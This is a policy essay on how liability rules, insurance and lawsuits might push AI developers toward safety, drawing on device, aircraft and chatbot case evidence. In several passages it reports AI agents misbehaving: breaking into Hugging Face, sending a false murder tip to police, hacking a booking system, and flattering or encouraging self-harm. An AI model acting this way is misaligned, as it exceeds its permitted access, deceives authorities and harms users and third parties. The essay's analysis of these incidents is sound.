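Developers know most about how careful they are. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies own an insurer together. Because each company would help pay for the others' disasters, each would have a reason to enforce standards, review the others' incidents and fund shared safety research. The article argues that lawsuits are a poor substitute because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements instead of expert investigations. Mutual insurance is a promising answer to the problem that outsiders cannot observe how careful developers are. However, a few rivals would be setting each other's standards, and they might agree on lenient ones or on ones that newcomers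 cannot meet.

### Weil's punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay in advance for risks of losses too large for any insurer to cover. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, describes this as letting people sue over near-catastrophic disasters. If an AI system causes limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of far greater harm, the developer would owe compensation for the limited harm and punitive damages for the greater risk.

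Let *P* be the chance of the uninsurable disaster, *H* its size and *q* the chance of a smaller incident with the same cause. For the developer's expected payments to match the expected disaster, the extra damages *D* after each small incident should be

$$D = \frac{PH}{q}$$

If a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 0.01% chance of happening, the expected loss is $10 million. If a smaller incident has a 10% chance of happening, the developer should pay an extra $100 million each time one happens, to match that expected loss. A developer with $400 million could pay that, but could not pay for the disaster.

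OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face seems to be the kind of incident Weil has in mind. Investigating the attack and repairing the servers probably cost little compared with the damage the same agents could have done to a hospital or a power grid, so compensation alone would give OpenAI little reason to prevent the next attack.

The proposal depends on small incidents happening before the worst failures, because otherwise there is nobody to sue beforehand. A jury would also have to estimate *P* and *H*, about which experts disagree enormously. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If the small incident in the example did $10 million of harm, the extra $100 million would exceed that ratio.

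A developer might also learn to prevent small incidents without reducing the risk of a large one, for example by blocking its agents from a few well-known websites. The damages Weil proposes would do the most good where both kinds of harm have the same cause and the developer can only reduce them together.

### Joint liability

Under joint liability, an injured person can collect the whole loss from any responsible party. If the other party in the 33% example has no money, the developer has to pay the full $1,000 million, so it takes full care. It also has a reason to choose its customers carefully, since it may have to pay for their mistakes. It could require a deployer to carry insurance before it supplies the agent.

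If the other party can pay, the developer can usually recover part of the money from it afterwards, which brings the developer's share back to 33%. Joint liability therefore restores the incentive to be careful mainly where the injured person would otherwise not be fully compensated. It does not strengthen that incentive for the developer with $400 million if nobody else in the chain is richer.

### What liability rewards in alignment work

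Alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, is one kind of care. A developer that thinks only about money will do this work to the extent that it reduces what the developer expects to pay. A harm leads to a payment only if someone notices it, traces it to the system and can collect from somebody. If this happens in half of all cases, the developer's costs in the example become $5 million, $5.5 million and $6.5 million, so it takes no care even though it could pay every claim.

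Some harms are hard to detect. Kahn reports that in October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police system had marked the tip as spam. Anthropic told the governments involved only months after the events, and seems to have discovered them by searching old logs. If it had not searched, probably nobody would have connected the tip with Anthropic.

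Other harms are too small to sue over. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person. That person is unlikely to hire a lawyer, but an agent that does this may do something similar when more is at stake. A chatbot that flatters millions of people into slightly worse decisions may also do great harm without giving any of them a claim they could prove.

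Liability gives developers the strongest reason to prevent mid-sized harms, which are worth suing over but don't cost more than the developer can pay. Work on those harms may also help prevent smaller and larger ones. When Anthropic trained models on explanations of good behaviour, the models also behaved better in situations unlike the training examples. But a developer that wants to reduce its payouts cheaply might prefer a filter that blocks only what led to the last lawsuit.

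The two liability rules also reward research differently. Suppose a developer already meets the negligence standard, and its researchers think a new alignment method costing $0.5 million would lower the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.02%. The method would prevent $0.8 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would save that amount in expected liability, so it has a reason to adopt the method. Under negligence, it would save nothing, because it already owes nothing and LawAI predicts that courts will consider only established techniques. This is a weakness of negligence, since a method can't become established until somebody uses it. Neither rule rewards a developer for the benefit its rivals get from copying the method.

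Strict liability also gives developers less reason to avoid safety research. A developer that studies its own system's failures creates evidence that it knew about them, which a plaintiff can use to prove negligence. Strict liability does not require that proof, so the research carries less legal risk, although punitive damages may still depend on what the developer knew.

A developer can also reduce its payments without reducing the harm. Suppose it spends $0.5 million on a button that a deployer's employee must press before the agent acts. The employee sees hundreds of requests an hour and approves them all, so the button prevents no harm. But if a jury then assigns 60% of the responsibility to the deployer, the developer's expected payments fall by 60%. If the developer installs the button and takes no other care, its total expected cost is $4.5 million, compared with $7 million for real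 care without the button. So it installs the button, and the chance of harm stays at 1%. The button creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A jury may well shift responsibility in this way, since people in Awad and colleagues' first experiments blamed a machine less when a person was supervising it.

Warnings can work the same way. A message telling users to check everything costs almost nothing and may persuade a jury that the user was careless. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that giving full responsibility to the party best able to prevent harm makes that party invest in reducing the harm instead of in bureaucratic processes that make it look blameless. This is true in the example, because a developer who had to pay for all the harm whatever the employee did would gain nothing by spending $0.5 million on the button.

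Some checks and warnings, however, prevent harm. A reviewer who has time to read each of ten daily requests might stop most of the dangerous ones, and a clear note about untested walking frames might have protected the care home's resident. A developer that pays for all the harm would still have a reason to provide such checks and warnings, because they make harm less likely.

### The dispute over strict liability in 2026

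Strict liability became an active political question after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. Existing law may be too uncertain to take the place of such rules, because a developer that cannot predict whether it will have to pay damages has less reason to be careful. The same article quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether developers must secure their models against causing harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

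Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes applying strict liability, the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, to advanced AI. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, starts from AI companies' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that no safeguard is perfect. Porcaro thinks strict liability would spare juries from having to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care means. Under the proposal, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might be jointly liable for the harm.

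Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes a similar case with the example of a neighbour's pet tiger. The owner gets most of the pleasure and puts the neighbours at risk, so strict liability does little harm if it persuades people not to keep tigers. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because many people benefit from AI models. The case for discouraging their use is much weaker than the case for discouraging careless testing.

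Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical injury and property damage, while AI agents have so far mostly stolen data. State legislatures could extend it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on their own, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Calo thinks negligence can still push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

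In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a bill for state legislatures to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly and jointly liable for catastrophes, including 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. Unlike Porcaro's proposal, it would exempt the businesses that deploy or host the models, though they could still be liable under other laws. It would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability under the bill. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto small companies that have little ability to test or fix the model.

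The model in this section supports that last provision, because a small company that agrees to pay for a catastrophe will not have the money. But the bill does not require insurance, and it applies only to very large harms, which developers are least able to pay for. A developer with $400 million would still face costs of $4 million, $5 million and $6.4 million, and would still take no care. The high threshold would also leave the Hugging Face break-in to ordinary law, so developers would not pay for the smaller incidents that Weil wants to use as warnings.

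Whether users should share the liability depends partly on who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Anat Lior, another law professor whom Axios interviewed, thinks the leading laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, and that companies whose own choices contributed to the harm should bear a share. That seems right for an agent that hacks a website on its own initiative. It is less convincing when a customer tells an agent to attack a competitor, because the customer could have prevented the attack at no cost by not ordering it.

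Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a harder case because the developer cannot monitor, repair or switch off a model once it has released the weights. It also earns nothing from most of the model's users. Making the developer pay for all the harm those users cause might end such releases, an objection Kahn lists. Exempting it would encourage them, since a developer could escape liability for its riskiest model by giving the weights away. Sam Altman has blamed powerful open models for a coming "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". He may be right, but his company, OpenAI, competes with those models.

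Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that openness should not decide whether a developer is liable. Choi traces the idea of an exemption to a doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits and that courts have since discredited. Spoiled food makes people ill even when a charity gives it away. The Future of Life Institute's bill takes a middle course, making the developer liable for five years after a release and only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. Developers could still argue that a catastrophe was not foreseeable, a defence much like the one they have under California's AB 316.

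Kahn's other main objection is that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a bank's careless use of its model may prefer to offer banking services itself, so that it can control how the model behaves. The developer would then have more reason to take care, because it would bear the full cost of its own decisions, but competition would suffer. Compulsory insurance would reduce competition further, since a large company can get cover more easily than a new one.

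Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on who should be liable for catastrophes. The bill OpenAI backed would have shielded developers from some of that liability. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, wants executives to face prison as well as heavy payments, and points out that state prosecutors could bring such cases even if the federal government did not. Prison has an economic advantage over payments because an executive can be imprisoned even if the company has no money. But the threat works only if prosecutors can prove that a particular executive is guilty.

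## How firms have responded to liability

In the economic models, a company that has to pay for harm can only choose how much care to take. Real companies can also stop selling the product, delay replacing it or leave the precautions to their customers. Researchers have measured how companies responded to changes in liability, but mostly for medical devices and small aircraft. There is much less evidence for AI, and it goes back only a few years.

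### Research spending and the cost of lawsuits

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs in the 1980s. It estimated that, at the average level of liability, these costs raised the ratio of research and development spending to sales by 15%. But at very high levels, companies with higher liability costs did less research.

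This study compares different companies, not the same companies before and after a change in the law, so the cause may run the other way, with companies that launch many new products attracting more lawsuits. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, admits that causality is hard to establish. He emphasises the reversal and concludes that heavy liability shuts innovation down, whereas later economists cite the 15% figure as evidence that liability encourages innovation.

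Viscusi reports that the contraceptive maker G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over an intrauterine device. The device brought in only $11 million a year, so Searle stopped selling it.

In a later study with a better comparison, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that when American states limited doctors' malpractice liability, medical device patents fell relative to states that did not. Doctors who worry about being sued will pay for equipment that makes injuries less likely, so a manufacturer may have a reason to improve safety even when its customers bear the liability. By the same logic, a care home that had to pay for every missed fall would have more reason to look for a good detector.

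### Five cents' worth of polymer

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked its implants until they noticed the devices breaking up inside patients. After Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

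Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Several other large suppliers, some of which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Implant patents by American companies also fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. This makes it less likely that the decline happened simply because patients lost interest in implants. Polymer suppliers kept inventing as before, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

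In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but this doesn't count any injuries that patients avoided because a bad implant never reached them.

### What companies do while a lawsuit lasts

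In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They compared each company's applications to sell new devices in years with and without mass litigation, using product categories without lawsuits as a control. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, a company was about 40% less likely to apply in the affected category. Its rivals in that category cut back by about half as much. Launches in other categories did not fall, and those in the affected category recovered soon after the lawsuits ended.

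Devices launched during and after litigation seem to have been safer, since fewer of their reported problems involved injury or death. This is weak evidence, because Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device. But the companies also filed more patents related to safety while they were being sued.

Firms probably held back new products partly because a redesign can look like an admission that the old design was defective. Launches stayed low until the lawsuits ended, whether that took three years or ten, which suggests that litigation delayed new products more than engineering work did.

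The same study found that reports of problems made lawsuits more likely only when the public could see them. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report problems to a hidden database, which received 5.8 million reports. The finding gives some support to the worry that liability discourages companies from studying their own failures.

### Frightened patients and safer scanners

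In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. Hospital staff had set the scanners incorrectly. Galasso and Luo (2019) found in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* that patents on controlling radiation then more than doubled relative to patents on other features of the same kinds of device.

Some of the improvements were simple, such as an alert when the dose was too high. Others replaced the method scanners had used for 30 years to turn X-ray data into pictures. The replacement was an old technique that manufacturers had shelved. It was slower and gave poorer images, but it needed much less radiation.

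The liability rules had not changed, and Galasso and Luo credit the news coverage, which made hospitals and patients more afraid of radiation. Hospitals did fewer high-radiation scans and replaced their scanners sooner. Manufacturers will therefore sometimes make a product safer because customers demand it. A lawsuit over a death also gets into the news, so it is hard to tell what the lawsuit achieves by itself.

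### Pilots who could no longer sue

In 1994, Congress exempted the makers of small aircraft from product liability once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that planes had fewer accidents once their makers were exempt. Tabarrok put the drop at 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

An earlier version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), puts the drop at about 11%. It compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the law, in a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. The manufacturers had built the exempt planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, so any improvement had to come from owners and pilots. Owners retired some of the old planes, and pilots flew the rest much less at night. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and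 file flight plans.

Part of the drop in accidents came from owners flying old planes less, which they could do without thinking about death. This may help explain why pilots responded when their families could no longer sue Cessna, even though their own lives were already at stake. Helland and Tabarrok also tested imaginary laws in earlier years and found no similar drop, so old planes were not simply becoming safer anyway. In a smaller comparison of only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes, the drop was about 15%, but it could have been due to chance.

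Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping older planes in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They blame this rise for a 90% fall in sales of new planes, and estimate that the resulting ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35%. That estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability.

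### How all of this can be true

| Study | What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Moore | Liability costs differed between companies | Other manufacturers | 15% more research at average costs, less at very high costs |
| Galasso and Luo, implants | Suppliers feared lawsuits after 1990 | Other medical devices | 36% fewer patents |
| Galasso and Luo, device lawsuits | Patients sued the manufacturer | Years and categories without lawsuits | New products 40% less likely until the lawsuits ended |
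| Galasso and Luo, scanners | News of overdoses, with no change in the law | Other features of radiation devices | Over 100% more patents on radiation safety |
| Helland and Tabarrok | Makers of old planes became exempt | Younger planes | 11 to 14% fewer accidents |

The size of the liability relative to the profit explains much of the difference. An ordinary manufacturer can afford to spend a little more on research to avoid lawsuits. DuPont left the market because no safety improvement to a five-cent part would have justified a $40 million legal bill.

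The effect of liability also depends on who can still prevent the harm. Holding Cessna liable for a 30-year-old plane could not improve that plane's design, but it could make a pilot slightly less careful. The aircraft results therefore do not show that manufacturers would build equally safe planes if nobody could ever sue them.

Fear of lawsuits may make companies do more research, but being sued can still slow them down. An improvement that a company could have made quietly before a lawsuit may be used as evidence against it afterwards.

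Finally, the studies measure different things, and only the aircraft studies count accidents directly. A fall in patents is a loss if the missing inventions would have helped people, but not if they would have harmed them, as the jaw implants that broke up in patients did.

### Character.AI closes its chats to teenagers

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a judge let most of her claims proceed. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It also introduced a system to check users' ages. Until the ban took effect, teenagers had a restricted version with a two-hour daily limit, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

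The lawsuits probably contributed, but Character.AI gave other reasons. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that the company cited news stories and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". These reasons overlap with the lawsuits, because several states began investigating the company after Garcia sued.

The ban changed who could use the chatbots but did not change how they behave, so a teenager who gets past the age check can talk to the same characters as an adult. *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports doubts about how well the checks would work. There is a little evidence that the chatbots themselves have improved. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the kind of conversation that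 Kentucky's attorney general had found in records from 2025. But this was one reporter's test, and a filter that blocks certain replies would give the same result as better training.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its public notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and says the platform will close unless it receives a workable offer. Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale, pointing out that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). If a buyer did so, the lawsuits would have protected minors for only about a year.

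### OpenAI's changes for minors

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The following month, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which let parents limit features and receive some warnings about a child in distress. In October, it announced that it had also retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts.

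It is less clear that the Raines' lawsuit caused the change. The Federal Trade Commission began asking OpenAI and other companies about chatbots and children in September 2025, and the Raines' story was widely reported. OpenAI had also withdrawn an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, because users complained. A company that competes for users has reasons besides liability to fix faults they notice, though many users enjoy flattery.

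Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI still lets teenagers chat with its AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that by June 2026 OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits and Florida had become the first state to sue it. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. His father objects to OpenAI being allowed to talk to children at all. With so many cases pending, it will be hard to attribute any later change by OpenAI to a single lawsuit.

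### Asking for stricter rules

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI wanted the law to also require developers to secure their models better and monitor them for break-ins during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

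OpenAI made the request before California sued it in November, so it was not responding to that lawsuit, though it may have expected one. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports a less flattering explanation, that smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same safeguards. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays" from its own new security measures, and a company that has already paid for such measures gains if its rivals must pay for them too.

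OpenAI also backed the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability. A company can consistently want both monitoring and limited liability, because it can budget for monitoring but cannot predict what a jury will award.

The rules OpenAI requested would apply during a model's training but would not affect what it is trained to do. A monitor might have stopped the July attack without reducing the agents' tendency to attack.

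### Insurers leave

Some insurers have responded to AI much as DuPont responded to jaw implants, by trying to limit their liability. In November 2025, several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to let them exclude AI losses from some business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, began offering insurers optional exclusions for generative AI.

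By then Air Canada had lost its chatbot case and the suicide lawsuits were under way. Besides the lack of past claims, insurers were cautious because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. They had also withdrawn from some kinds of cover in the liability crisis of the 1980s, after paying out more than they collected in premiums. Viscusi reports that their losses stabilised once most states had limited damages.

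A premium based on precautions gives the care home a reason to take care. A policy that excludes all AI losses removes that reason, though the home then bears the full risk, which may make it choose a detector more carefully. But a serious injury might also bankrupt the home, leaving the resident without compensation.

### From jaws and planes to models

The aircraft evidence applies poorly to a chatbot that its developer runs and updates every week. Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the pilots' behaviour only because the manufacturers could no longer change the planes. OpenAI can change ChatGPT on any day, so exempting it from liability would remove a reason for it to take care, even though it is the party best able to do so. Users also have less control than pilots. A care home resident cannot do anything about a detector that misses falls, although the home can restore a night round.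 An open model released years ago is more like an old plane, since its developer can no longer repair the copies that people have downloaded.

The implant evidence is more worrying for AI, and Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where it might apply. A large company may sell a general model to hundreds of small ones that would go bankrupt after a serious lawsuit, leaving the victims to sue the supplier. If the fall detector's developer pays such a supplier £500 a year, refusing to serve care homes may be the supplier's cheapest precaution. The comparison has limits because, unlike DuPont's polymer, a general model makes decisions and may be what fails to recognise the fall. Making its supplier liable could therefore improve how well falls are recognised.

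An AI company is very unlikely to delay new models for seven years during a lawsuit, as device makers have done with new products, because competition is too fast and an update costs far less than a new implant. However, each update also lets plaintiffs compare the model before and after, so a company may hesitate to make the change that would look most like an admission of fault.

Unforeseen failures are a harder problem. Scanner makers knew they had to reduce radiation, which they could measure. An AI developer first has to find out what its system might do wrong, and the hidden device reports suggest that publishing what it finds invites lawsuits. California's complaint already uses OpenAI's admissions against the company.

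Lawsuits also seem to give firms more reason to change access than to change training. A lawyer can easily show a jury that an app had no age check, and the judge in Garcia's case accepted that as a possible design defect. It is much harder to show that different training would have changed a particular reply. A developer trying to avoid the next lawsuit will therefore probably add an age check first, even if retraining the model would protect more people.
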